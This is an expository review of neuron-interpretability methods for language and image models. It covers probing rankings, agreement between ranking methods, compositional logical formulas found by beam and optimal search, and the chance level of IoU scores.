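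### Finding part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3 by attribution

Saki Norouzi and colleagues started from the neurons' influence on the output of Llama-3-8B. They looked for neurons involved in producing four kinds of next word: nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Their first step was integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much a neuron contributes to an output:

attribution = a × (1/m) Σₖ P′(k·a/m), for k = 1 to m

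Here a is the neuron's actual activation, P is the probability of the output, and P′ is the slope of that probability as the activation changes. The calculation moves the activation from zero to a in m steps (ten in this study), averages the slopes at those steps, and multiplies the average by a.

For each incomplete sentence, they kept the 5% of neurons in each layer with the highest attributions, or about 700. For each tag, they then kept the 100 neurons that appeared most often in these lists.

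Some neurons have high attributions whatever the next word is. To remove them, Saki Norouzi and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which compares how often a neuron made the list for each tag (O) with how often it would be expected to if the tag made no difference (E):

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Their data for this stage contained about 1,000 nouns, 1,000 verbs, 250 adjectives and 150 adverbs. Suppose a neuron was on the list for 240 of these 2,400 sentences. The expected counts would be 100, 100, 25 and 15. If the actual counts were 130, 70, 25 and 15, the statistic would be 9 + 9 = 18. That is above 7.8, the cutoff for a p-value of 0.05 with four tags, so the filter would keep the neuron. The filter kept 5,228 of about 6,600 candidates, or 1.1% of all the neurons they considered.

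They then trained a separate classifier for each layer to predict the next word's tag in new sentences. Its inputs recorded which of the selected neurons were among the top 5% for that sentence. Accuracy averaged 84%, rising from 73% in the first five layers to 92% in the last five. The final layer's classifier was 91% accurate with only 97 neurons. Always guessing "noun" would have been right about 42% of the time.

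These accuracies are weaker evidence than they seem. The attributions measure each neuron's contribution to the model's predicted output, so the classifier's inputs depend on the word whose tag it has to predict. The classifier was also not compared with one trained on random neurons. In 31 of the 32 layers, the reported scores are identical to two decimal places with and without the chi-squared filter, even though the filter removed over half the candidates in the final layer. The classifier therefore provides no evidence that the filter improves the selection.

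For the ablation experiment, Saki Norouzi and colleagues did include a control, which used equally many random neurons in each layer. With 200 sentences for each tag, these were the shares of next words that changed their part of speech:

| Original part of speech | Changed after disabling selected neurons | Changed after disabling random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
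| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The large difference shows that the selected neurons matter for the choice of the next word. But they were selected for their influence on the output, and most random neurons probably have little influence. A stricter control would disable neurons that had high attributions but failed the chi-squared test. The experiment also appears to have disabled the neurons for all four tags together. If so, it can't show that the verb neurons affect verbs more than nouns.

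### Separating the ranking from the probe

Researchers usually test a ranking by giving its top neurons to a probe and measuring the accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this accuracy depends on the quality of both the ranking and the probe. Earlier studies had tested each ranking with the same kind of probe that produced it, so it was unclear whether high accuracy came from the ranking or the probe.

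To separate the effect of the probe from that of the ranking, Antverg and Belinkov combined each probe with every ranking. They used multilingual BERT, nine languages, 13 grammatical features and three layers, which gave 156 usable combinations of language, feature and layer. For each combination, they trained a linear and a Gaussian probe on neurons from seven rankings. Six were the rankings from LCA, the Gaussian method and the difference of averages, each in its original and reversed order, and the seventh was random. Their version of LCA ranked neurons by their average absolute weight over all the values of a feature, because they found that the original merging procedure ranked unimportant neurons too highly when a value needed only a few neurons.

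In slightly under half of the 156 combinations, every original ranking beat the random one, which in turn beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the rest, one probe with a random or reversed ranking did better than the other probe with its own best ranking. A researcher comparing only the accuracies would have concluded that a random list of neurons was better than a carefully chosen one.

In some of these cases, including most of the part-of-speech combinations, the Gaussian probe came out ahead. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorisation, which they measured by selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on random tags assigned to word types. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe had lower selectivity than the linear probe in every combination. Parts of speech include many function words, and a probe can memorise that "she" is a pronoun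 and "the" is a determiner without finding anything that pronouns or determiners have in common.

In other cases, the Gaussian probe failed and the linear probe did better. Real activations often don't follow the bell curve that the Gaussian probe assumes. For example, a few extreme values can stretch the fitted curve so far that it describes most of the words badly. Adding such a neuron can lower the probe's accuracy, which sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common value. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had noted this limitation of their probe. It had not favoured a pair of fastText dimensions that carried information about number in Portuguese but did not look jointly Gaussian. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports that the Gaussian probe's estimate of mutual information can fall as it receives more neurons. An extra neuron cannot reduce the true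 information, so the fall must come from a poor fit.

The Gaussian ranking has the same weakness. If an informative neuron's activations don't follow a bell curve, adding the neuron may not improve the probe, in which case the greedy search will skip it.

The rankings are easier to compare when the probe stays the same. Each probe did significantly better with the original rankings than with the random one, and better with the random one than with the reversed ones, so all three methods find informative neurons. The linear probe did best with the Gaussian ranking for small sets of neurons and with LCA's ranking for larger ones. One likely reason is that the Gaussian method's greedy search tests every neuron at the first step but only a tiny fraction of the possible sets after that. The ranking by difference of averages usually came third, but when Antverg and Belinkov changed neurons' activations,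 the neurons from this ranking had the largest effect on multilingual BERT's output.

### How much the rankings overlap

Antverg and Belinkov also counted how many of the top 100 neurons the rankings share. Two random lists of 100 neurons from a layer of 768 would share about 13 (100 × 100/768), and three would share about 1.7 (100 × (100/768)²).

The three methods shared more than 1.7 neurons in all 156 combinations, a low threshold that two shared neurons are enough to exceed. LCA and the difference of averages usually had the largest overlap. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to both methods looking for neurons that separate the values of a feature.

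The most striking overlap was between rankings that one method produced for two languages, so it doesn't show that different methods agree. Using the difference of averages in layer 7, Spanish number and French number shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, compared with the 13 expected by chance. This suggests that multilingual BERT represents number with many of the same neurons in both languages. LCA's rankings overlapped less across languages, and the Gaussian rankings hardly overlapped at all. This may be partly because the Gaussian method's greedy search could pick a different member of a group of similar neurons in each language.

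In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the difference of averages gave overlaps at or above chance for every pair of rankings, including pairs for different features. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some XLM-R neurons encode several features. But the method would produce the same pattern if a few neurons had much larger activations than the others, because those neurons would tend to rank high for every feature.

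### Using agreement to judge the methods

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, used agreement between ranking methods to measure the methods' quality. They had the same doubts about judging rankings by a probe's accuracy. When they trained a probe on BERT neurons to distinguish words with a given part of speech from an equal number of other words, 100 random neurons gave 92% accuracy, compared with 95% to 98% for neurons the ranking methods chose. Since nobody knows the correct list of neurons for a tag, they proposed treating the methods as voters. Neurons that many methods select should be more informative, and a method that selects them should be more reliable.

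They compared six methods. Three of these train a linear probe: Lasso with an L1 penalty, Ridge with an L2 penalty, and LCA with both. The others were the Gaussian method, the difference of averages, and a ranking by IoU with the tag. For each method, they took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons for a tag and calculated two scores. Average overlap is the mean IoU between a method's list and those of the other methods. NeuronVote is the IoU between its list and a combined list that gives more weight to neurons near the top. The results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers, were:

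| Method | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Some pairs of methods agreed much more than these averages. The overlap reached 66% between the difference of averages and LCA, and 64% between LCA and Lasso. But the difference of averages and IoU shared at most 30% of their neurons, even though both work directly from activations. Random lists overlapped with the others by less than 3%.

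Agreement also varied between layers. LCA's NeuronVote score in BERT fell from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while the score for the difference of averages fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. In the last layer of RoBERTa, Ridge scored 0.510, well above LCA and Lasso. Fan and colleagues suggest that the neurons there are highly correlated, which suits Ridge's L2 penalty.

A high score doesn't prove that a method is correct, because methods can agree for reasons unrelated to the network. Three of the six methods are the same linear probe with different penalties. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and skew the vote. They argue that this hasn't happened, because the highest-scoring method, the difference of averages, doesn't use a probe.

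However, the difference of averages is more closely related to the linear probes than it looks. Fan and colleagues trained each probe on equal numbers of words with and without the tag. When all the weights are zero, the slope of such a probe's average loss with respect to the weight of neuron n is

−(μₙ₁ − μₙ₀) / 4

where μₙ₁ and μₙ₀ are the neuron's average activations on words with and without the tag. A strong enough L1 penalty keeps every weight at zero. As the penalty gets weaker, the first neuron to receive a weight is the one with the steepest slope, which is the one with the largest difference in averages. Lasso and LCA therefore start from the same neuron that the difference of averages ranks first. They can diverge as more neurons enter, but a strong penalty keeps them close to this starting point. Fan and colleagues set both penalties to 0.01, a thousand times the values that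 Dalvi and colleagues had chosen for LCA, although the values may not be directly comparable between models.

These methods can also share mistakes. Unless researchers normalise the activations first, the difference of averages, Lasso and LCA with a strong L1 penalty all tend to favour neurons with large activations. In an appendix, Fan and colleagues tested a version of the difference of averages that reduces this problem by dividing by the neuron's range on words with the tag. They judged the new method by its agreement with the existing ones, so a method that repeated their shared errors would have scored better.

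A low score doesn't prove that a method is wrong either. The Gaussian method scored lowest, possibly because it fits some neurons poorly. Its greedy search could also have made it disagree with the other methods by skipping neurons that duplicate ones it had already chosen. Fan and colleagues accept that a method that found an entirely different set of neurons would score badly, but they consider this more of a theoretical problem than a practical one. However, Durrani and colleagues found that many different subsets of neurons carry the same information, which suggests that the problem could easily arise in practice.

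## How are logical formulas fitted to a neuron?

Mu and Andreas start from a single neuron and look for the combination of concepts that best matches its firing, rather than starting from a tag and ranking neurons against it. A combination can describe neurons that no single tag can, such as one that responds to only some verbs, or to verbs and one particular adverb.

### Building a formula one concept at a time

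Once researchers choose a threshold, a neuron can be represented by the set of inputs on which it fires, and a concept by the set of inputs on which it holds. A formula combines the concepts' sets using AND, OR and NOT. For example, "verb AND NOT auxiliary" holds on every token that is a verb but not an auxiliary such as "is" or "have". A formula's length is the number of concepts in it, so this one has length 2.

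Trying every formula would take far too long. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas:

1. Score every single concept by its IoU with the neuron and keep the ten best.
2. Combine each of the ten with every concept in the inventory, using AND, OR and AND NOT.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas reach a chosen maximum length, then return the one with the highest IoU.

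With a maximum length of 1, this is the procedure that Bau and colleagues used in 2017.

The invented neuron from earlier fires on 50 of 1,000 tokens, and 40 of those firings are on verbs. Suppose that 40 of the 100 verbs are auxiliaries and that the neuron fires on only two of them. Excluding auxiliaries loses two firings but gets rid of 38 tokens on which the neuron was silent. Suppose also that the word "never" occurs eight times and the neuron fires on six of these. The search could then build this formula:

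| Formula | Tokens where it holds | Firings among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 100 | 40 | 40/110 = 0.36 |
| Verb AND NOT auxiliary | 60 | 38 | 38/72 = 0.53 |
| (Verb AND NOT auxiliary) OR "never" | 68 | 44 | 44/74 = 0.59 |

The final formula is much more informative than "verb". It covers 88% of the neuron's firings, up from 80%, and the neuron fires on 65% of the tokens where the formula holds, up from 40%.

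A little algebra shows when an extra clause raises the score. The IoU of a formula is

IoU = I / (F + E)

where I is the number of firings the formula covers, F is the neuron's total number of firings, and E is the number of false alarms, meaning inputs where the formula holds but the neuron is silent. Suppose an OR clause adds i firings and e false alarms. The IoU rises if i/e is greater than the current IoU. "Never" adds six firings and two false alarms, a ratio of 3, which is well above 0.53. An exclusion raises the IoU if the ratio of firings to false alarms that it removes is lower than the current IoU. For auxiliaries the ratio is 2/38, or 0.05, compared with a score of 0.36.

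A new clause therefore only has to fit better than the existing formula, which is easy when that formula fits badly. If the IoU is 0.05, adding an OR clause helps even if the neuron fires on only one in 20 of the inputs it adds. Formulas for poorly explained neurons can thus easily include loosely related concepts, and some clauses will raise the score only by chance.

### The sentence-pair experiment

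Mu and Andreas trained their sentence-pair network on natural language inference, the task of classifying whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They used the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,000 sentence pairs.

The network starts with a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads in both directions, which turns each of the two sentences into a vector of 512 numbers. The network then joins the two vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product into one vector of 2,048 numbers. This vector goes through two layers of 1,024 neurons, each followed by a ReLU, and then to an output layer that chooses one of the three answers.

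Mu and Andreas labelled the neurons in the second of the 1,024-neuron layers because they wanted neurons close to the model's decision. Earlier studies of recurrent networks had mostly followed the hidden state from word to word. Here each input is a whole pair of sentences, so a grammatical label applies to the pair rather than to a single word. For example, the concept "noun in the premise" holds if the premise contains a noun anywhere.

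Mu and Andreas listed each of their 2,000 words once for the premise and once for the hypothesis, which gave 4,000 concepts. The four overlap concepts hold when the IoU between the two sentences' sets of words is above 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. They also added an operator called NEIGHBORS. For example, NEIGHBORS(couch) holds if the sentence contains any of the five words closest to "couch" in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. This lets a formula include a group of related words that counts as only one concept.

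Many neurons in the layer rarely or never fired, so Mu and Andreas kept only those that fired on at least 500 of the 10,000 pairs in their probing dataset. The counts in their appendix imply that only about 75 of the 1,024 neurons passed, so their conclusions about language are based on a fairly small group from one network.

### What the sentence-pair formulas describe

The labelled layer feeds straight into the output, so each neuron has one weight for each answer, and these weights show which answers it favours. Here are three of the formulas of length 5 that Mu and Andreas discuss:

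| Neuron | Formula | IoU | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | (((premise has "man" AND NOT hypothesis has "man") OR hypothesis has "eating") AND NOT premise has "woman") OR hypothesis has "dancing" | 0.123 | Favours contradiction |
| 99 | (overlap above 75% AND NOT hypothesis has an adjective AND NOT premise has "people") OR premise has "basket" OR premise has "TV" | 0.118 | Favours entailment |
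| 473 | Premise has a singular or plural noun AND NOT hypothesis has "sleeping" AND NOT hypothesis has "alone" AND NOT hypothesis has "nobody" | 0.586 | Counts against contradiction |

Mu and Andreas call neuron 870 gender-sensitive. It tends to fire when the premise mentions a man and the hypothesis doesn't, and it pushes the network towards "contradiction". In one of their two example pairs, the premise is "A man in a hat is working with flowers" (slightly shortened) and the hypothesis is "Women are working with flowers". In the other, the premise is about a "guy" and the hypothesis is about a woman. This pair also fits their description, but it doesn't satisfy the formula, because the premise lacks the word "man". The neuron apparently responds to something broader than the word "man", and the low IoU is consistent with this.

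Neuron 99 fires when the hypothesis largely repeats the premise, as when the premise is "A girl in a pumpkin dress sitting at a table" and the hypothesis is "There is a girl in a pumpkin dress sitting at a table". High overlap often goes with entailment, but not reliably, since "the dog chased the man" and "the man chased the dog" contain the same words. Excluding hypotheses with adjectives makes some sense, because an added adjective often introduces a claim that the premise doesn't support. The clauses about baskets and televisions have no obvious connection with the rest. Because the IoU is so low, they would raise it if they matched about one additional input that activates the neuron for every eight that don't.

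Neuron 473 has by far the highest IoU of the three, yet Mu and Andreas describe it as "unclear". SNLI premises are photograph captions, and nearly all of them contain a noun. Few hypotheses contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", so the formula holds on most pairs. If a formula held on every pair, its IoU would equal the share of pairs on which the neuron fires, so a neuron that fired on 5,860 of the 10,000 pairs would score 0.586. Neuron 473's high score is therefore mostly a result of how often it fires. The excluded words are probably the informative part of the formula, because they suggest that the neuron fires by default and stops when the hypothesis contains a word typical of contradictions.

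The same problem affects single concepts. When Mu and Andreas allowed only one concept per label, the most common labels were "singular noun in the premise" (17 neurons) and "singular noun in the hypothesis" (14 neurons). Together these make up about 40% of the neurons they analysed. A very common concept overlaps well with any neuron that fires often, so we can't conclude from these labels that the 31 neurons specialise in nouns.

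Labels that name rarer words are more convincing, especially when other evidence supports them. Neuron 15 fires when the hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", and neuron 39 fires when it contains "nobody". Both make the network more likely to predict contradiction. A separate statistical analysis of SNLI had already found that "sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in the corpus. The formulas therefore match a known bias in the training data, even though the search did not use that analysis. Mu and Andreas also used such labels to write sentences that mislead the network.

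Their appendix lists 25 neurons in numerical order rather than choosing the clearest ones, and the words in some of the formulas also form recognisable groups. Neuron 302 responds to hypotheses with "for", "to", "home", "after" or "their", and it favours "neutral". These words often introduce a purpose, destination or relationship that a photo caption neither confirms nor rules out. In one example, the premise is "Toddler walking along path" and the hypothesis is "Toddler is walking to his mom". Neuron 362 responds to "outdoors", "outside", "near", "there" and "not", and it favours "entailment", perhaps because vague statements such as "there are people outside" are often true of a photograph.

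Neurons rarely share longer formulas. At length 1, only 39% of the labels belonged to a single neuron, compared with 86% at length 3 and 100% at length 10. Mu and Andreas interpret this as evidence that the neurons are more specialised than single concepts suggest. But the inventory allows hundreds of billions of formulas of length 3, so even two neurons with very similar behaviour will rarely get exactly the same one. For example, two of the labels at length 3 both require a noun in the hypothesis and an overlap of no more than 50%. They count as different specialisations only because one excludes the word "outside" and the other excludes "there".

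### What the image formulas describe

Mu and Andreas also labelled the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and bridges. They used 1,105 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. Annotators had marked these concepts on the images pixel by pixel, so each input to a formula was a pixel rather than a whole image. A formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" describes regions of an image where the water is not blue.

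The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Longer formulas barely improved these scores, but scores for the sentence-pair neurons were still rising with more than 30 concepts. No short formula from the language inventory seems to describe those neurons fully, although some of the continued rise may be due to chance.

The average conceals large differences between neurons:

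| Neuron | Best single concept | Best formula of length 3 | IoU at length 1 | IoU at length 3 | IoU at length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Vineyard | Vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 24 | Fireplace | Fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 32 | Red | Fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | 0.045 | 0.058 | 0.069 |

A formula with three concepts more than doubles the score for neuron 7 and shows that the neuron responds to planted fields in general. For neuron 24, extending the formula from three concepts to ten adds almost nothing to the score. Mu and Andreas count it among the neurons that respond to unrelated things, which made up 31% of the sample they inspected.

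For neuron 32, the formula with the higher IoU is the worse explanation. After looking at the images, Mu and Andreas concluded that the neuron detects red things, as the single-concept label had already indicated. Fire stations, bullrings and boxing rings often contain red areas, and together they overlap with the firings better than the concept "red" does. A higher IoU therefore doesn't guarantee that a formula describes what the inputs have in common.

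### Why a better fit can go with worse predictions

Mu and Andreas next asked whether neurons with well-fitting formulas help a model answer correctly. For each neuron, they measured the model's accuracy on the inputs where that neuron fired, and correlated this accuracy with the neuron's IoU. In the image classifier, the correlation was 0.31 with formulas of length 10. In the sentence-pair network, it was −0.60 with formulas of length 3, so the model tended to be less accurate when neurons with better-fitting formulas fired.

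They attribute this to the very different kinds of concept in the two inventories. The image concepts are things people consider relevant to recognising a scene, such as beds and bathtubs, so a neuron that matches them is probably tracking something useful. The language concepts are words, tags and amounts of overlap, and no short formula over these can decide whether one sentence follows from another. A neuron that such a formula describes well is probably following a shortcut that works on many training examples and fails on others.

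This account fits how the correlations change with formula length. In the image classifier, the positive correlation became stronger as the formulas grew longer. In the sentence-pair network, the negative correlation was clearest when the formulas were short, as expected if simple rules are the problem. Mu and Andreas conclude that whether a good formula indicates a good neuron depends on the concepts in the inventory.

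The negative correlation could have another cause. As neuron 473 illustrates, a sentence-pair neuron can get a high IoU by firing often. If it fires on most pairs, the model's accuracy on those pairs will be close to its overall accuracy. A neuron that fires less often might fire mainly on unusually easy pairs, such as obvious contradictions, and have a lower IoU. Several neurons of each kind would produce a negative correlation even if neither kind made the model's answers worse. Comparing neurons that fire equally often would help separate the two explanations.

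### How many formulas beam search leaves out

Beam search looks at only a minute fraction of the possible formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, by Biagio La Rosa and Leilani Gilpin, gives an expression for the total when each step adds one new concept to the end of the formula:

number of formulas = Σₖ cᵏ⁻¹ × m(m − 1)…(m − k + 1), for k = 1 to n

Here m is the number of concepts, c is the number of ways to connect them and n is the maximum length. With 1,198 image concepts, three connectives and a maximum length of 3, there are about 15 billion formulas. Some are equivalent, such as "A OR B" and "B OR A", but the number is still very large. In the same setting, a beam search that kept five formulas at each step scored about 54,000 formulas, or one in 290,000. The sentence-pair inventory has over 4,000 concepts, which gives about 10²⁰ formulas of length 5.

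La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that scoring every formula would take about 400 million hours per neuron. This seems far too high. They assume 0.005 seconds per formula, so scoring all 15 billion formulas would take about 21,000 hours, which is still almost two and a half years per neuron.

Beam search can miss a good formula if its parts score badly on their own. Suppose another invented neuron fires on exactly 20 of the 1,000 tokens, namely the nouns with fewer than four letters. These are ten different words, such as "man" and "dog", and each occurs twice. The dataset contains 250 nouns and 400 words with fewer than four letters:

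| Candidate | Tokens where it holds | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 250 | 20/250 = 0.08 |
| Fewer than four letters | 400 | 20/400 = 0.05 |
| "man" (or any of the other nine words) | 2 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| Noun AND fewer than four letters | 20 | 20/20 = 1 |

The ten individual words have the highest scores at the first step, so they take all ten places. The search then joins words with OR, because this gives the largest gain at each step. If the maximum length is 3, it returns a formula such as "man OR dog OR car", with an IoU of 0.30, and never tries the perfect formula of length 2.

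If the maximum length is 10, the search eventually lists all ten words and reaches an IoU of 1, matching the rule on this dataset. But only the rule would correctly predict that the neuron fires on "cat" in a new text. Increasing the maximum length can therefore make up for a poor search on the probing dataset without giving a label that works on other texts.

### Finding the best formula with bounds

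La Rosa and Gilpin designed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among formulas up to a chosen length. It calculates the highest and lowest IoU that each formula could have, then rejects a formula without scoring it if its highest possible IoU is below another formula's lowest possible IoU.

The bounds come from counts that the search already has for single concepts. Take the neuron that fires on 50 tokens. "Verb" covers 40 firings and has 60 false alarms. Suppose that another concept, "word ending in -ed", covers 8 firings and has 32 false alarms. The IoU of "verb OR word ending in -ed" depends on how much the two concepts overlap, but the separate counts limit the possibilities:

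- The formula covers at least 40 firings, if all 8 are also verbs, and at most 48, if none are.
- It has at least 60 false alarms, if all 32 are also verbs, and at most 92, if none are.
- Its IoU is therefore at least 40/(50 + 92) = 0.28 and at most 48/(50 + 60) = 0.44.

The search has already found "(verb AND NOT auxiliary) OR 'never'", with an IoU of 0.59, so the new formula can't be the best. But extending it might produce a better one, so the search also calculates an upper bound on the IoU of all its extensions. This bound assumes the best case, in which further concepts cover as many additional firings as any concept in the inventory could and add no false alarms. The search drops the formula and all its extensions only if the bound is too low.

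At each stage, the search works on the candidate with the highest upper bound on IoU. It starts with rough bounds from totals over the whole dataset. If the candidate still looks promising, it calculates tighter bounds image by image, and only then extends the formula or computes its exact IoU. Each time it finds a formula with a higher guaranteed IoU than the best so far, it discards every candidate whose upper bound is below that value. This can't discard the best formula, because the upper bounds never underestimate a formula's IoU.

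La Rosa and Gilpin tested the search on image classifiers with three sets of concepts. They allowed formulas of up to three concepts and compared their search with a beam search that kept five formulas at each step. For ResNet-18, the average times per neuron were:

| Number of concepts | Do concepts overlap? | Optimal search | Ordinary beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | No | 0.08 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
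| 847 | No | 91 seconds | 450 seconds |
| 1,198 | Often | 5,768 seconds | 5,929 seconds |

In the hardest setting, the optimal search calculated bounds for about 128 million formulas per neuron but had to compute the exact IoU of only 47 on average. The bounds can also speed up beam search. In the same setting, a beam search that used them to decide which formulas to score took 123 seconds per neuron, about 48 times faster than the ordinary version, and returned the same formulas.

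### How far beam search falls short

With the guaranteed best formulas available, La Rosa and Gilpin could check the ones that beam search had found. They compared the two for three image classifiers, using the inventory of 1,198 overlapping concepts:

| Network | Beam-search formulas they classed as non-optimal | Share of these with a lower IoU | Average IoU, beam search | Average IoU, optimal search |
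|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 82% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 98% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 73% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The average IoUs cover only the neurons for which the two searches gave different formulas. The abstract of *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* reports that 10–40% of formulas are suboptimal, but that range includes formulas that have the same IoU as the best one and only connect the concepts differently. Without these ties, the shares are about 7%, 23% and 28%.

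The gains in IoU are small, so beam search usually comes close to the best possible score, but even a small gain can come with a completely different label. For neuron 41 in ResNet-18, beam search found "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat" (IoU 0.0687), while the best formula was "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop" (IoU 0.0691). A person reading the first formula would probably decide that the neuron detects meat, and a difference of 0.0004 is too small to justify changing that interpretation. As La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge, quite different formulas can fit a neuron almost equally well. When they do, reporting a few of the best formulas would be more honest than reporting one.

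For other neurons, beam search made a more important error. It labelled neuron 30 "balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette", with an IoU of 0.088, while the optimal search found "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", with an IoU of 0.100. Beam search often missed formulas that use AND or AND NOT because, as in the example with short nouns, a concept can match poorly alone but very well in combination.

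These percentages depend on the settings. Mu and Andreas kept ten formulas at each step rather than five, which should make the search less likely to miss the best one. But they also used up to ten concepts for images and five for many of the published sentence-pair formulas, which gives the search many more possible formulas to miss. The optimal search becomes much slower as the maximum length increases, and La Rosa and Gilpin's results at length 3 don't show how good those longer formulas were.

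### Clauses that the data cannot test

Among the ties, La Rosa and Gilpin found formulas with clauses that no image in the dataset could confirm or refute. One was

(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room

This suggests that the neuron responds to ball pits unless they are in dining rooms, but none of the images shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the exclusion only affects flowers. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which doesn't exclude ball pits in dining rooms. The two formulas hold on the same parts of the images, so they have the same IoU.

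Grammatical labels can have the same fault. If each token has only one part-of-speech tag, "verb AND NOT determiner" holds on exactly the same tokens as "verb", so the extra clause adds no information about the neuron. In other cases a clause may depend on very few examples. The formula for neuron 39 in the sentence-pair network requires "nobody" in the hypothesis and excludes premises with the word "hair". Probably only a handful of the 10,000 pairs contain both words, so the exclusion is weak evidence of how the neuron would respond to new sentences about hair.

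Researchers can detect both problems by counting, for each AND NOT clause, the inputs that satisfy the rest of the formula but are excluded by the clause. If there are none, the clause is untested, and if there are only a few, its effect on the IoU is weak evidence.

### Why language is harder to search

The optimal search is fastest when many inputs have only one concept, because the counts for those inputs are exact. If "verb" and "adverb" never apply to the same token, the search can add up their firings and false alarms to get the exact IoU of "verb OR adverb". Where concepts overlap, the search has only a range of possible IoU values, so it can rule out fewer formulas early.

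In Mu and Andreas's language data, almost every input satisfies many concepts. A pair of sentences with 20 different words can match up to 20 word concepts, as well as a dozen or more tags and several overlap concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin cite this experiment as one that would slow their search, and they suggest changing the dataset as a possible remedy.

Labelling individual tokens should be easier. If the only concepts are part-of-speech tags, no two overlap, so the search could calculate every score exactly. But the formulas would be much less interesting, because AND would never hold, AND NOT would change nothing, and the best formula would be either a single tag or several tags joined by OR. Adding words, morphological features or positions in the sentence would allow richer formulas but also bring back the overlaps that slow the search.

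La Rosa and Gilpin tested only convolutional image classifiers and left transformers and other kinds of data to future work. Their method does not depend on images, since it needs only yes-or-no data about where a neuron fires and where each concept holds. A transformer language model produces an activation for every token, so these data are easy to obtain. The model's size is a greater obstacle. The largest image inventory required 96 minutes per neuron. At that rate, labelling the 459,000 neurons that Saki Norouzi and colleagues considered in Llama-3-8B would take about 84 years on one machine. The faster beam search would still take almost two years, but the work is easy to divide among many machines.

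*Semantic Regexes* (2025), another approach for large language models, also uses a restricted language but replaces the grammatical inventory with descriptions inspired by regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. Each description combines primitives, which specify the text to match, with modifiers, which narrow or widen the match. The primitives cover both exact patterns of characters and abstract ideas, so a description can go beyond the words and tags that Mu and Andreas used.

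Like a logical formula, a semantic regex is meant to be less ambiguous than a description in ordinary English. Mu and Andreas fixed their inventory of concepts before they looked at any neurons, whereas *Semantic Regexes* examined real features of language models and revised its language until it could describe all of them. This makes it less likely that a feature will get a poor label because the right concept is missing. But the language was bound to cover those features, so testing how widely it applies requires features that weren't used to design it. Abstract concepts also make scoring harder. A program can check whether a sentence contains "nobody", but a person or another model has to judge whether a passage fits an abstract idea, and their mistakes affect how well the description seems to fit.

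## How often would a label fit by chance?

A label can score well even if the neuron is unrelated to the concept it names. A neuron that fires half the time overlaps with any common tag, and a search through thousands of words will find some that match a neuron's firings by chance. Researchers can rule out most of these chance matches, but they have seldom done so for linguistic labels, and nobody seems to have published a figure for how many of those labels are false.

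### The score of an unrelated label

Suppose a neuron fires on a share a of the inputs, a concept holds on a share c, and the two are independent. They coincide on a share ac of the inputs, and at least one of them occurs on a share a + c − ac, so the expected IoU is roughly

IoU = ac / (a + c − ac)

In the invented dataset of 1,000 tokens, the neuron fires on 5% of tokens and 10% are verbs. An unrelated neuron with the same firing rate would score about 0.034, so the actual score of 0.36 is ten times what chance would give. But the chance score rises steeply with the firing rate:

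| | Label holds on 10% of inputs | Label holds on 60% | Label always holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires on 5% of inputs | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.05 |
| Neuron fires on 50% of inputs | 0.091 | 0.375 | 0.50 |

A label that always holds has an IoU of exactly a, the neuron's firing rate, and an unrelated label that holds less often has a lower expected IoU. An IoU therefore means little until we compare it with a.

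This makes it hard to compare IoUs from different studies. Bau and colleagues set each threshold so that the neuron fired on 0.5% of image locations, so the expected score for an unrelated label was at most 0.005. Their minimum score of 0.04 is eight times that. Mu and Andreas used the same firing rate for their image neurons, whose IoUs averaged 0.059 with single concepts, but their sentence-pair neurons could fire on any share of the pairs from 5% up. Neuron 473's IoU of 0.586, about ten times the image average, mostly reflects how often the neuron fires.

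Correlation avoids this problem. For yes-or-no data it is

correlation = (p − ac) / √(a(1 − a)c(1 − c))

where p is the share of inputs on which the neuron fires and the label holds. If the two are independent, p is about ac and the correlation is about zero, whatever the firing rate. The invented verb neuron has a correlation of 0.54 with "verb". A neuron that fires at random half the time has an expected correlation of zero with a label that holds on 60% of inputs, even though its expected IoU is 0.375.

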